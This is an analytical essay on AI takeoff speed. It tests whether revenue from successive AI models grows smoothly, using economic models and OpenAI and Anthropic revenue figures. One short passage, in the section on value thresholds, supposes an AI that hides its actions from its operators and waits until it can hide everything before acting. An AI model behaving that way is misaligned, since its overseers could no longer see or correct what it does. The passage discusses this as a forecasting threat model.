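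| Yearly AI revenue reached without a jump | Probability on the late-jump view | Shift in the odds towards the gradual view | Gradual view's probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2/3 | 1.5 | 60% |
| $100 billion | 1/3 | 3 | 75% |
| $1 trillion | 1/6 | 6 | 86% |

A defender of the late jump answered that nobody had made this prediction. The half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, can't be derived from the law of conservation of energy, and physicists do not count this against the law or pretend that it implies a very wide range of possible half-lives. Similarly, the belief that some future kind of AI will advance suddenly does not imply anything about how much today's kind will earn. That estimate depends on what the systems can do and how large their markets are. Translation alone is supposedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were using bad machine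 translation in the 1990s, so a billion dollars of revenue was never in doubt.

The reply works at lower levels of revenue but weakens as revenue rises. Christiano argued that if ordinary AI transforms the world before the later jump, that is the slow takeoff he predicted. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff therefore has to believe that earlier systems will stop short of transforming the world, a threshold of perhaps $10 trillion a year. They need not say where revenue will level off, but each tenfold rise leaves less room below that threshold.

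### Thresholds in what a capability is worth

AI Impacts examined three more general reasons why value might arrive suddenly even if capability improves steadily. The simplest is a payoff threshold, a level of capability at which a small improvement sharply increases value. For example, boats may improve gradually for centuries but become much more valuable once one can reach the next island.

AI Impacts replies with a thought experiment. Suppose guns fire at 100 metres per second, and a gun that fires at just over 500 is a hundred times more useful than one that fires at just under 500. Manufacturers know how valuable the faster gun would be, so they will develop it even if it costs nearly a hundred times as much as an ordinary one. Buyers then get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money doesn't suddenly jump.

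In an invented example, an ordinary gun costs $100 and is worth $100, and its speed improves by 2 m/s a year. A 500 m/s gun is worth $10,000. It would cost $40,000 to make today, but that cost halves every five years.

| Year | Cost of a 500 m/s gun | Speed of the best gun on sale | Value per dollar of the best gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | 100 m/s | 1 |
| 5 | $20,000 | 110 m/s | 1 |
| 10 | $10,000 | 500 m/s | 1 |
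| 15 | $5,000 | 500 m/s | 2 |
| 20 | $2,500 | 500 m/s | 4 |

Someone makes the fast gun in year 10, as soon as it is profitable. Value per dollar doesn't jump that year and rises gradually afterwards, but muzzle speed jumps from 118 m/s in year 9 to 500 m/s in year 10. By AI Impacts' formula, that is a discontinuity of 190 years, which the group would call large.

The reply therefore keeps growth in value smooth while allowing capability to jump. AI Impacts acknowledges this and gives nuclear weapons as an example. For AI, this is a serious concession. If full generality is worth a hundred times as much as the best partial system, developers will spend up to a hundred times as much to reach it, and a very large step in capability will look to their investors like an ordinary return. That return does not address people's worries about what such a system could do.

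The reply also depends on manufacturers knowing about the threshold and on effort producing progress towards it. If an engineer instead finds a trick in year 3 that makes the fast gun for $500, value per dollar jumps from 1 to 20 overnight. Somebody also has to want what lies past the threshold. One of Yudkowsky's thresholds is an AI's ability to hide its actions from its operators. A system that could hide 95% of what it did would have reason to wait, and one that could hide everything would have reason to act, so a small gain in skill might change its behaviour abruptly. No developer is investing to get that ability, so there's no rising effort to offset the gain.

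AI Impacts adds that a general case for payoff thresholds would not show that AGI is especially likely to have one. The human-competition threshold is meant to fill this gap. Where people do nearly all the thinking, an AI slightly worse than a person might be worth little and one slightly better might be worth a great deal. AI Impacts answers that people differ in ability. If a machine's skill at some job rises by 10 points a year and workers' skills are spread evenly from 50 to 150, the machine overtakes them one after another over ten years. If all the workers fall between 99 and 101, it overtakes them in about ten weeks. AI Impacts thinks the narrow case unlikely but would reconsider if evidence showed that the human range is very narrow on some important ability. It adds that a machine may be better than a particular worker at some tasks and worse at others, so even a single worker does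 not mark a threshold unless an employer has to choose either the person or the machine for everything.

The uneven-skills argument starts from that last possibility. To fully replace a person, a system needs a minimum level of every skill the job requires, and by the time it has the last one it will be far better than people at some of the others. A car that is safe enough to drive itself everywhere might be much better than any human at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety would improve suddenly when such cars became common. AI Impacts replies that the same thing should happen whenever one process replaces another, yet large discontinuities are rare. It adds that people can use a machine's strengths before it has all the skills, as drivers already do with navigation. The group admits that this doesn't work for every skill. For example, a human driver can't use the fast reactions of a computer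 that cannot drive safely.

### When the worst-done task limits output

Economists have a more precise account of why the last missing skill might matter so much, using models in which the weakest task affects output most. In Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, making a product takes several tasks. Its quality is found by multiplying the qualities of all of them, so one badly done task lowers the value of the others. A stricter form, called Leontief production, makes output equal to that of the worst-performed task.

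Suppose building a piece of software involves ten tasks, each of which takes a programmer an hour. An AI that does some of them perfectly, at negligible cost, frees the programmer to work on the others.

| Tasks automated | Human hours per piece | Output per programmer | Gain from the latest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | |
| 1 | 9 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.25 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.33 |
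| 8 | 2 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | no limit from human hours | |

Automating the first nine tasks raises output by 9 units, 5 of which come from the ninth task. Automating the tenth removes the limit on output altogether. Critics of the smoothing argument have this pattern in mind, but automating just the first task still raises output by 11%. If a programmer costs $100,000 a year, that gain is worth about $11,000 a year to the employer, which is plenty to pay for a software subscription. The strong version of the critics' argument therefore does not follow from this table.

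The conclusion that most of the value arrives near full generality follows much more easily if the AI is mediocre at everything. Suppose a system does all ten tasks needed to make a product at 90% of the required quality. In Kremer's model, the product has 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its full value. At 50% quality it has about a thousandth of its full value, and at 99% it has 90%. Developers who improve all ten skills together, as those training general-purpose models tend to do, could spend years with a product that is nearly worthless without human help.

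*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among such tasks. When machines take over some of them, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. In the example, a programmer relieved of nine tasks has ten hours for the tenth. If quality rose in proportion to time, which is surely too generous, the programmer would do that task ten times as well as before, and a machine that only matched the old standard would cut the product's value by nine tenths. The last task therefore becomes harder to automate, because the machine has to match someone who spends all their time on it.

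Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, connects this to a May 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans thinks this can make workers more valuable, but only if better or cheaper service brings in enough demand. Otherwise there may be fewer lawyers. He also warns that adoption can be lumpy. Automating one task changes the return on automating another, so firms may take up several tools at once.

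Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, attribute a similar lumpiness to the work of checking AI output. A person has to check the result when an AI does a single step, but only the last result when it does several steps in a row. A longer chain therefore saves checks but is more likely to contain a failure. In a hypothetical example based on their logic, a job has ten steps that each take a person ten minutes. Checking takes eight minutes whatever the length of the chain, the AI's running time is negligible, and after a failure the AI repeats the whole chain. A chain of n steps, each with reliability p, then takes 8 ÷ pⁿ minutes of checking on average.

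| Reliability per step | Cheapest arrangement | Human minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | a person does everything | 100 |
| 64% | five chains of two steps | 98 |
| 70% | two chains of three, two of two | 79 |
| 80% | two chains of five | 49 |
| 90% | one chain of ten | 23 |
| 99% | one chain of ten | 9 |

Up to about 63% reliability, better AI is worth nothing to this firm. Then the AI goes from doing none of the steps to doing all ten but saves only two minutes, so, as with the gun, use jumps without a similar jump in benefit. A developer with only this customer would earn nothing from several generations of improvement. With many customers, adoption is more gradual because firms differ in how long a check takes. If a check takes four minutes, the AI becomes worth using at 40% reliability, and if it takes two minutes, at 20%.

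Demirer and colleagues tested the mechanism on descriptions of business processes and occupations, combined with data on which tasks people give to Anthropic's AI. Steps done by AI came in consecutive blocks far more often than chance would produce. Among similar steps, those with neighbours done by AI were more likely to be done by AI themselves, and workflows used AI for fewer of their suitable steps when those steps were scattered. The researchers had to use a language model to generate the order of tasks within occupations, though that order agreed substantially with two sets of documented sequences. These results support the idea that tasks depend on their neighbours, but they don't measure how much anyone earned below or above a threshold.

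*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth in the economy as a whole will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit total output. For example, computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, so the main benefit of automation comes from moving more tasks from people to machines.

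How long the delay lasts is in dispute. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a forecast from the Jones and Tonetti paper that output will be 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. In the same paper's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier than even that scenario assumes, and so puts growth by 2040 at 30% or more.

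Weak links only partly support critics of the smoothing argument. They push most of the value towards the end, but Jones and Tonetti use them to explain why growth will not explode, since each remaining link holds output back until someone automates it. For value to arrive both late and suddenly, the last several links have to be automated at about the same time.

### How many products fit before full automation

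In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson's best guess is that AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI that can do 20% of them, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He counts AI as able to do a task only if organisations would profit from making the adjustments needed to hand it over and could make them within a year.

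The starting point, automating a fifth of work, is already a very large business. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half goes to workers, so a fifth of their work is worth roughly $10 trillion a year. The ten-task table gives a similar figure, because automating two tasks raises output by a quarter, and a quarter of $50 trillion is $12.5 trillion. If Davidson is right about the order of events, the strong version fails well before full generality.

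The number of model generations that fit into the gap depends on how much more effective compute each one uses than the last. The counts below include the final, fully general system.

| Size of the gap | Each generation uses 3 times as much | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 | 1 | less than 1 |
| 10,000 times | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 million times | 17 | 8 | 4 |

In the central case, with tenfold steps, a developer could sell three more products between the 20% system and the fully general one. If the share of tasks rose evenly with each tenfold increase, each generation would add 20% of cognitive work, worth about $10 trillion a year. A developer that kept one per cent of that value would earn $100 billion a year from each step.

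Time limits intermediate products more than the size of the gap does. Effective compute in the largest training run grows with better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets. Davidson estimates that human investment alone would increase it by about 0.5 tenfold steps a year, which would cross the gap in eight years. Once AI helps with the research and he allows for uncertainty in the inputs, the median falls to about three years, with a one-in-ten chance of less than ten months. Three years divided among four generations leaves nine months for each, longer than the cheapest release interval in some rows of the earlier model. Ten months would leave about ten weeks for each, too little time for most customers to reorganise their work around a product. Davidson also argues that firms normally take decades to rearrange jobs so that machines can do part of them. If they have only a few years,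 a system that can do part of a job without rearrangement may be nearly as hard to build as one that can do all of it.

Davidson's estimate cannot settle the dispute with Yudkowsky, because he assumes that capability improves continuously with research effort. If the share of tasks AI can do stayed near 20% through most of the gap and then shot up, the gap would be just as wide, but the products inside it would hardly differ from one another. Davidson adjusted his probabilities by eye to allow for some such jumps.

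He also notes that the gap cannot be larger than the distance from today's largest training run to AGI, a limit that matters more the sooner one expects AGI. When he samples many possible values, this constraint alone lowers the median gap from 10,000 times to about 2,000 times. If AGI needs only a hundred times the effective compute of the largest run so far, the gap must be less than a hundred times. With each new product using ten times the effective compute of the last, that leaves room for at most one intermediate product after the 20% system.

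## What successive generations of models have earned

OpenAI reportedly earned $28 million in 2022, when GPT-3 was its main product for most of the year. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that by August 2026 OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $105 billion a year. Everything the two companies sold in between was an intermediate product, so the strong version of the critics' case, that such products earn little, is hard to maintain. Using figures Christiano made up for a late jump, reaching $100 billion of revenue without such a jump triples the odds in favour of the gradual view, although his opponents never agreed that they had predicted low revenue.

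The smoothing argument holds only if each better model earns more than the last, roughly in line with the improvement, and soon enough to help pay for its successor. The run rates below are the longest record available for checking this. I calculated the starred figures by subtraction or multiplication.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2B | $0.1B* | $2.1B | Company statements and press reports, compiled by Epoch AI |
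| End of 2024 | $5.5B* | $1B | $6.5B | The same |
| End of 2025 | $21B* | $9B | $30B | The same |
| End of March 2026 | | over $27B* | about $55B | Press reports, compiled by Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | | $47B | | Press report |
| August 2026 | over $40B | $65B (end of July) | $105B | Press reports, compiled by Epoch AI |
| End of September 2026 | close to $50B | | | Company statement |
| End of November 2026 | $50B | | | Press report, unnamed sources |

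The May figure comes from Fortune (2026). The last two come from a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Leaked figures can be far off. On 29 September, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources in *Scoop* who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later said on the record that the company had ended September close to $50 billion.

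The two companies also count sales through cloud platforms differently. OpenAI reports only the share of the customer's payment that the platform passes on, while Anthropic reports the full price. If a customer pays $100 and the platform passes on $70, OpenAI reports $70 and Anthropic reports $100. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's, but each company's growth rate is still useful as long as its method stays the same.

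### Checking the run rates against published accounts

Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026 in an S-1, the prospectus a company must file before it sells shares to the American public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, called it the first full view of the company's finances. Auditors must examine the annual accounts in an S-1, but the quarterly figures may be unaudited. OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027, so its full results are not public.

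Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The 2025 figure is about half of the $9 billion run rate at the end of that year, as expected for a company growing so fast. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* takes its third-quarter total from an unnamed source. Quarterly revenue can be multiplied by four to compare it with the run rates reported at the time.

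| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Revenue × 4 | Run rate reported during the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second | $11.56B | $46B | $47B in May |
| Anthropic, third | $16.96B | $68B | $65B at the end of July |
| OpenAI, third | $10B | $40B | over $40B in August |
| Both, third | $27B | $108B | $105B in August |

They agree closely, so the press reports of run rates seem to have been about right, apart from the $70 billion leak.

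I can also use them to check Christiano's argument about raising $X. In my example based on it, each system cost twice as much as the one six months earlier, so earnings had to double every six months. Combined revenue grew about fourteenfold in the two years to the end of 2025, doubling every 6.3 months. In the first eight months of 2026 it doubled roughly every four months. OpenAI's revenue alone grew a little more slowly. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) found that it grew by a factor of 3.2 a year between the end of 2023 and August 2025, doubling about every seven months. But my example was about profits, and a company can double its revenue while its losses grow.

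### Does revenue follow capability?

OpenAI's annualized revenue was $13 billion in August 2025, the month it released GPT-5, and about three times that a year later, shortly before GPT-6. It had grown at almost the same pace over the twenty months before August 2025. This steady growth through several releases, without long flat stretches followed by jumps, is what we would expect if the smoothing argument is right.

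Individual releases varied much more. People familiar with OpenAI's finances told the *Journal* that sales surged after GPT-6 came out in September 2026, with the run rate rising from over $40 billion in August to close to $50 billion at the end of September before stalling. They blamed much of the stall on the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2, the company's latest model. At the end of November the run rate was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook, which implies an outlook of around $62 billion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that one early tester "genuinely hated" parts of the model and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he admired its ability to operate a computer.

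Customers apparently paid for improvements they noticed, and a new version number alone earned nothing. This mildly supports the first link, that partial capability is valuable. It is worse for the third, because a laboratory that counts on each release to fund the next may get no extra revenue from one of them. But two months is a short time, and Google and Amazon also released well-received models in late November and early December.

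To say whether revenue rises "in proportion", one needs a scale for capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index is Epoch AI's single score per model, combined from many benchmarks. You and Bye mention a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, that relates AI revenue to the automation of coding and AI research. A simple rule for relating revenue to test scores would be that revenue rises tenfold for every 15 index points. A step of s points then multiplies revenue by

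10^(s/15)

Each point adds about 17%, and a 5-point step multiplies revenue by about 2.2. A company with a run rate of $50 billion would expect a model 5 points better to raise that to about $108 billion once customers had fully adopted the model. It would expect a model 1 point better to raise the run rate to only about $58 billion, and could easily miss that gain among month-to-month changes in sales.

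The rule can also be run backwards, to find how many points each period's growth would require.

| Period | Growth in combined run rate | Index points required by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1 times | 7.4 |
| 2025 | 4.6 times | 9.9 |
| January to August 2026 | 3.5 times | 8.2 |

This comes to about 25 points in 32 months, or between 9 and 10 a year. If the best score rose faster, revenue lagged behind the rule, perhaps because customers adopted the models slowly or competition held down prices.

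There are good reasons not to rely on such a rule. Test scores and revenue have both risen almost every year, so they would seem related even if one had little to do with the other. The sample is also tiny. The Decoder reports an analysis in which OpenAI and Anthropic took 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI startups. The rule does badly when applied to each company separately. Epoch AI found that, after each passed $1 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold. The rule would imply that Anthropic's models improved by 15 points a year and OpenAI's by 8. It is more plausible that Anthropic was taking customers from a larger rival, which is why You and Bye combine the two companies.

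The rule also can't hold indefinitely. Another 45 points would multiply $105 billion by a thousand, to about the output of the world economy. Before then, either revenue must grow more slowly for each point, or AI will have changed the economy so much that the old comparison means little.

### Who pays, and for what

A company's total revenue may hide a payoff threshold in one line of business, because growth in other lines can make up for slow growth in that one. OpenAI and Anthropic began with very different customers. The Information reported that virtually all of OpenAI's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, while most of Anthropic's came from developers who paid to build its models into their own software. At the time of that analysis, the two companies optimistically projected a combined $85 billion of revenue for 2027. By August 2026 they were already earning at a higher annual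 rate than that.

OpenAI's business has since become more mixed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites a report that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, up only slightly from the previous quarter. Revenue rose by nearly half in the same quarter, so most of the increase must have come from somewhere else. OpenAI told Forlini that its run rate from business customers had doubled.

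These figures allow a rough estimate of the split between business and consumer revenue. If the total run rate rose by half while the business part doubled and the rest stayed flat, business revenue was half of the total at the start of the quarter and two thirds at the end. That would leave about $17 billion of the $50 billion total for consumers. OpenAI says advertising in ChatGPT, which it launched in 2026, reached an annualized $3 billion. Subscriptions would then make up the other $14 billion, or about $11 a month per paying user. If consumer revenue instead grew by a tenth, the business share at the end of the quarter would be closer to 60%.

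| Line of business | OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Business contracts and developer access | roughly $30–33B | estimate from the growth rates above |
| Consumer subscriptions | roughly $14–17B | the same |
| Advertising | $3B | company statement |

Advertising revenue depends mostly on how many people use a product and how often. A better model may attract more users, but ad revenue is a poor measure of what the latest improvement was worth. Business spending is a better measure, since firms can compare the bill with the hours they save.

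According to Anthropic's filing, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to 30 September 2026, compared with more than 950 a year earlier. About 250 had brought in at least $10 million each. Over half of the 11,900 used both the developer platform and at least one of Anthropic's own applications that quarter, up from about 30% of such customers at the end of 2025. This overlap makes it harder to divide revenue neatly between developer access and applications. Coding tools account for much of Anthropic's revenue surge in early 2026.

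China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to an October 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The money comes from consumer apps, access to models, projects for businesses and governments, licensing fees, and indirect gains in cloud computing and advertising. Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money* contrasts this with overseas companies' reliance on subscriptions and direct payment for access. The mix also varies widely within China. Zhipu got 85% of its revenue from installing models on business customers' own machines, whereas MiniMax got 71% from consumer apps, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026).

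Under the 15-point rule, a tenfold gap in revenue would mean that the Chinese firms' models were 15 points behind. But a price war could also explain the gap, even if the models were equally capable. In 2024 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek set off a 92% collapse in the price of developer access, and Zhipu and MiniMax had to change their business models before they listed their shares. Customers presumably gained a lot from the cheaper models, but almost none of that gain showed up in revenue. Revenue is therefore a lower bound on the value of AI, but not a good estimate of it.

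### Why falling prices hurry developers along

A model's price falls after its release even if the model does not change, because rivals learn to match it and computing gets cheaper. A price that falls 92% in a year at a steady rate drops 19% a month and halves in a little over three months. A developer that kept selling the same capability would need 12.5 times as much use by the end of the year to earn what it did at the start.

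OpenAI has cut prices too. The Straits Times attributes part of the company's third-quarter recovery against Anthropic to aggressive price cuts and new models. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which is meant for routine work such as processing invoices and costs half as much as two other models in the same range. A firm may not need the best model for such work, so the developer has to sell better models to customers with harder tasks.

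The earlier model of release intervals can show how strong this pressure is. There, a release cost F, and holding back a year's progress forwent k of yearly revenue. Now add the revenue that a laboratory loses on the model it already sells. If that model earns R a year at launch and its price falls at a continuous rate δ, then t years later the laboratory has lost about δRt of yearly revenue, as long as t is short. If a new release restores the original earnings, the loss averages δRT/2 over an interval of T years. It adds to the cost of waiting, and the cheapest interval becomes

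T = √(2F/(k + δR))

With F at $0.5 billion, k at $4 billion and R at $10 billion, the intervals are as follows.

| Fall in price per year | δ | Cheapest interval |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 6 months |
| 50% | 0.69 | 3.6 months |
| 92% | 2.53 | 2.2 months |

Quick price falls can therefore more than halve the time between releases, so customers see smaller steps. The calculation ignores any extra use that lower prices bring in, which would weaken the pressure to release sooner. It also assumes that the new model commands a premium until rivals catch up. If rivals match it on the day of its release, the laboratory has paid F and restored nothing. GPT-6.2 came close to that outcome, though because customers saw little in it to pay more for.

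### How slow adoption can hide a jump

Revenue might also grow smoothly when capability does not. Suppose a new model is worth ten times as much to customers as the old one from the day it goes on sale, but firms take time to reorganise their work. Each month, spending closes a tenth of the remaining gap to its new level. The table compares this case with that of a developer whose models improve a little every month, so its revenue grows at a constant rate and reaches the same level after a year.

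| Months after the start | Revenue after one sudden tenfold jump | Revenue with steady improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The two cases look the same in the first and last rows. Growth of 7.5 times a year is the annualized pace that You and Bye calculated for the two companies in 2026. Shorter periods distinguish the cases better, because a jump brings its fastest growth early. The companies' combined revenue grew by about 1.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, which is much closer to the steady column than to the other.

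Anthropic's quarterly revenue has grown less steadily. It was roughly $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, by subtraction from the published totals. It then grew by 145% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a critical threshold around the release of Opus 4.5 in late 2025, as ChatGPT had for chat, and that growth might settle down once customers had caught up. They describe such growth as a series of stacked S-curves, each starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter fits the end of one such curve, although OpenAI's price cuts may also have contributed.

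Most of the growth came from existing customers. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much as before. Total revenue over the previous twelve months had grown about thirteenfold. If the retention figure covers all customers, about two thirds of current revenue came from firms that were already customers a year earlier. Some of them gave the tools to more staff, and others let newer models do more of each job, but the accounts don't separate the two.

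Even if model progress stopped tomorrow, You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while. If combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and capabilities then stop improving, they still expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually. Most of that revenue would come well after the release of the models that generated it.

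## Coding assistants as a test of a 2021 forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky rarely gave numbers, but they came close when they discussed AI that writes software. In the summer of 2021, OpenAI released Codex, a model that turns plain-English instructions into code. Microsoft's GitHub was letting a limited group of programmers try Copilot, an assistant that ran on Codex and suggested the next few lines as they typed. Neither product had earned much yet, so later sales are a reasonable test of what the two men expected.

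### What each of them expected

On 14 September 2021 Christiano said that Codex was still not useful, though it was a radically better demonstration than anything before it. He expected its value to be modest relative to the cost of the research. Prefacing the estimate with "maybe something like", he guessed that this value would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double every year.

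Yudkowsky gave no figures. He said he should not be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two and lots of programmers adopted it. He did expect its ability to jump at various points over the years, and some imitators to appear outside OpenAI. He thought income was most likely to jump in lightly regulated businesses, among which he counted AI companions as well as coding.

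Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to turn this into a bet and couldn't. Yudkowsky was willing to consider betting on every outcome except Christiano's path. Christiano wanted to set a single level of income, with one of them betting on more and the other on less. He said that only a big jump in value would surprise him more than it would surprise Yudkowsky, and that a disappointing product would not. Yudkowsky then suggested that Christiano should win if income followed a smooth exponential and that he himself should win if it looked "jumpier", but neither could say how to measure that. Both also doubted that income was a fair measure. Christiano pointed out that slow adoption by programmers could hide a jump in ability, and Yudkowsky raised his point that competition could hold down earnings.

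Yudkowsky and Christiano had more success finding a testable disagreement about mathematics. In comments on the published conversation, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano's first answer was below 4%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky's view of how suddenly ability can improve. It is little evidence about income, since Christiano had added that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic impact.

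### What the products earned

On Christiano's path, yearly doubling from $10 million in September 2021, the top of his range, gives about $42 million in October 2023 and $210 million in early 2026.

GitHub Copilot, the direct descendant of the product he was discussing, grew at almost exactly the rate he forecast. Microsoft told investors that Copilot had more than a million paying subscribers in October 2023 and 4.7 million in January 2026, so the number doubled about every twelve months. At the individual price of $10 a month, those subscribers would pay about $120 million and $560 million a year. On that estimate, Copilot's revenue was a little under three times his forecast on both dates.

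Later products grew much faster. Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI, made by the start-up Anysphere. Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for handing over whole programming jobs, and it became generally available in May 2025. The figures below are run rates from company statements, except Cursor's $2 billion, which comes from a press report.

| Product | From | To | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
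| Christiano's path | | | 12 months |
| Copilot (paying subscribers) | 1 million, October 2023 | 4.7 million, January 2026 | 12 months |
| Cursor | $100M, January 2025 | $500M, June 2025 | 2 months |
| Cursor | $500M, June 2025 | $1B, November 2025 | 5 months |
| Cursor | $1B, November 2025 | $2B, February 2026 | 3 months |
| Claude Code | over $500M, early September 2025 | $1B, November 2025 | under 3 months |
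| Claude Code | $1B, November 2025 | over $2.5B, 12 February 2026 | a little over 2 months |

In February 2026 Cursor and Claude Code together had a run rate of about $4.5 billion, 21 times what Christiano's path gives for that month. The market had doubled almost nine times in under four and a half years. His forecast was about value, which is normally larger than revenue, so he probably underestimated value by even more. OpenAI's current Codex, an agent that shares only its name with the 2021 model, is harder to include because OpenAI sells it as part of ChatGPT subscriptions.

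Christiano correctly predicted that people would pay for a long series of useful versions of coding assistants. Copilot's first customers bought suggestions for the next few lines. Later products answered questions about a whole body of code, then edited several files at once, then took a job from a written request to a tested change. Programmers paid for these intermediate products at each stage. But Christiano was wrong about the starting level, since Copilot found paying customers within a year of his calling Codex not useful. He was also wrong about the pace once agents arrived.

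Yudkowsky's forecast was less committal, so it is harder to call wrong. Coding assistants did not stagnate for five years or spread through the profession in two. The steep growth came in the fourth year, and much of it went to the outside imitators he had expected. His choice of coding as a likely place for a jump in income looks good.

### Seven weeks in early 2026

Anthropic's total run rate grew most sharply. The company said in April that it had passed $30 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026), up from the $14 billion it had disclosed in February, a figure that The State of AI repeats. Later figures come from SiliconANGLE (2026) for May, Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) for July and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* for the autumn.

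| Period in 2026 | Run rate at start and end | Time to double at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 12 February | $9B to $14B | 10 weeks |
| 12 February to 6 April | $14B to $30B | 7 weeks |
| 6 April to late May | $30B to $47B | 11 weeks |
| Late May to 31 July | $47B to $65B | 20 weeks |
| 31 July to 30 September | $65B to $71B | 16 months |
| 30 September to 31 October | $71B to $81B | 5 months |

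The published accounts confirm the surge. Subtraction from the totals in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives first-quarter revenue of $4.73 billion. Adding up the run rates day by day from January to March gives only $3.9 billion, but a run rate lags by about two weeks when growth is fast. Correcting for that lag raises the total to about $4.7 billion, nearly the same as the recorded revenue.

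It is less clear how much of the surge came from coding. SiliconANGLE calls Claude Code one of the main contributors to Anthropic's growth, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) credits enterprise adoption and Claude Code. On 12 February, Claude Code accounted for a little over $2.5 billion of the $14 billion, and Anthropic said the product's run rate had more than doubled in the roughly six weeks since New Year. If it had kept doubling every six weeks, it would have reached about $6 billion by 6 April. That growth would account for roughly a fifth of the $16 billion increase.

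Most of the rest must have come from customers who build Anthropic's models into their own software or run them on long automated jobs. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that people who use Claude Enterprise for work other than coding cost their employers under $75 a month on average, or $900 a year. Ordinary office use is therefore too small to explain the rest, since Anthropic would have needed about 18 million new users of this kind in seven weeks. Some of the developer revenue also comes from coding, because products such as Cursor pay Anthropic for its models. So coding's share of the surge was probably well above a fifth, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

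The main cause seems to have been existing customers spending more, as with Anthropic's growth over the whole year. In an April statement carried by Asianet Newsable, Anthropic said the number of business customers spending over $1 million a year had doubled from 500 to more than 1,000 in under two months. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than 1,900 customers brought in at least $1 million over the twelve months to September, and that about six times as many, 11,900, brought in more than $100,000. With spending distributed that way, if every customer had spent 2.1 times as much and nobody new had signed up, the number above $1 million would have grown about 1.8 times, which is most of the doubling Anthropic reported.

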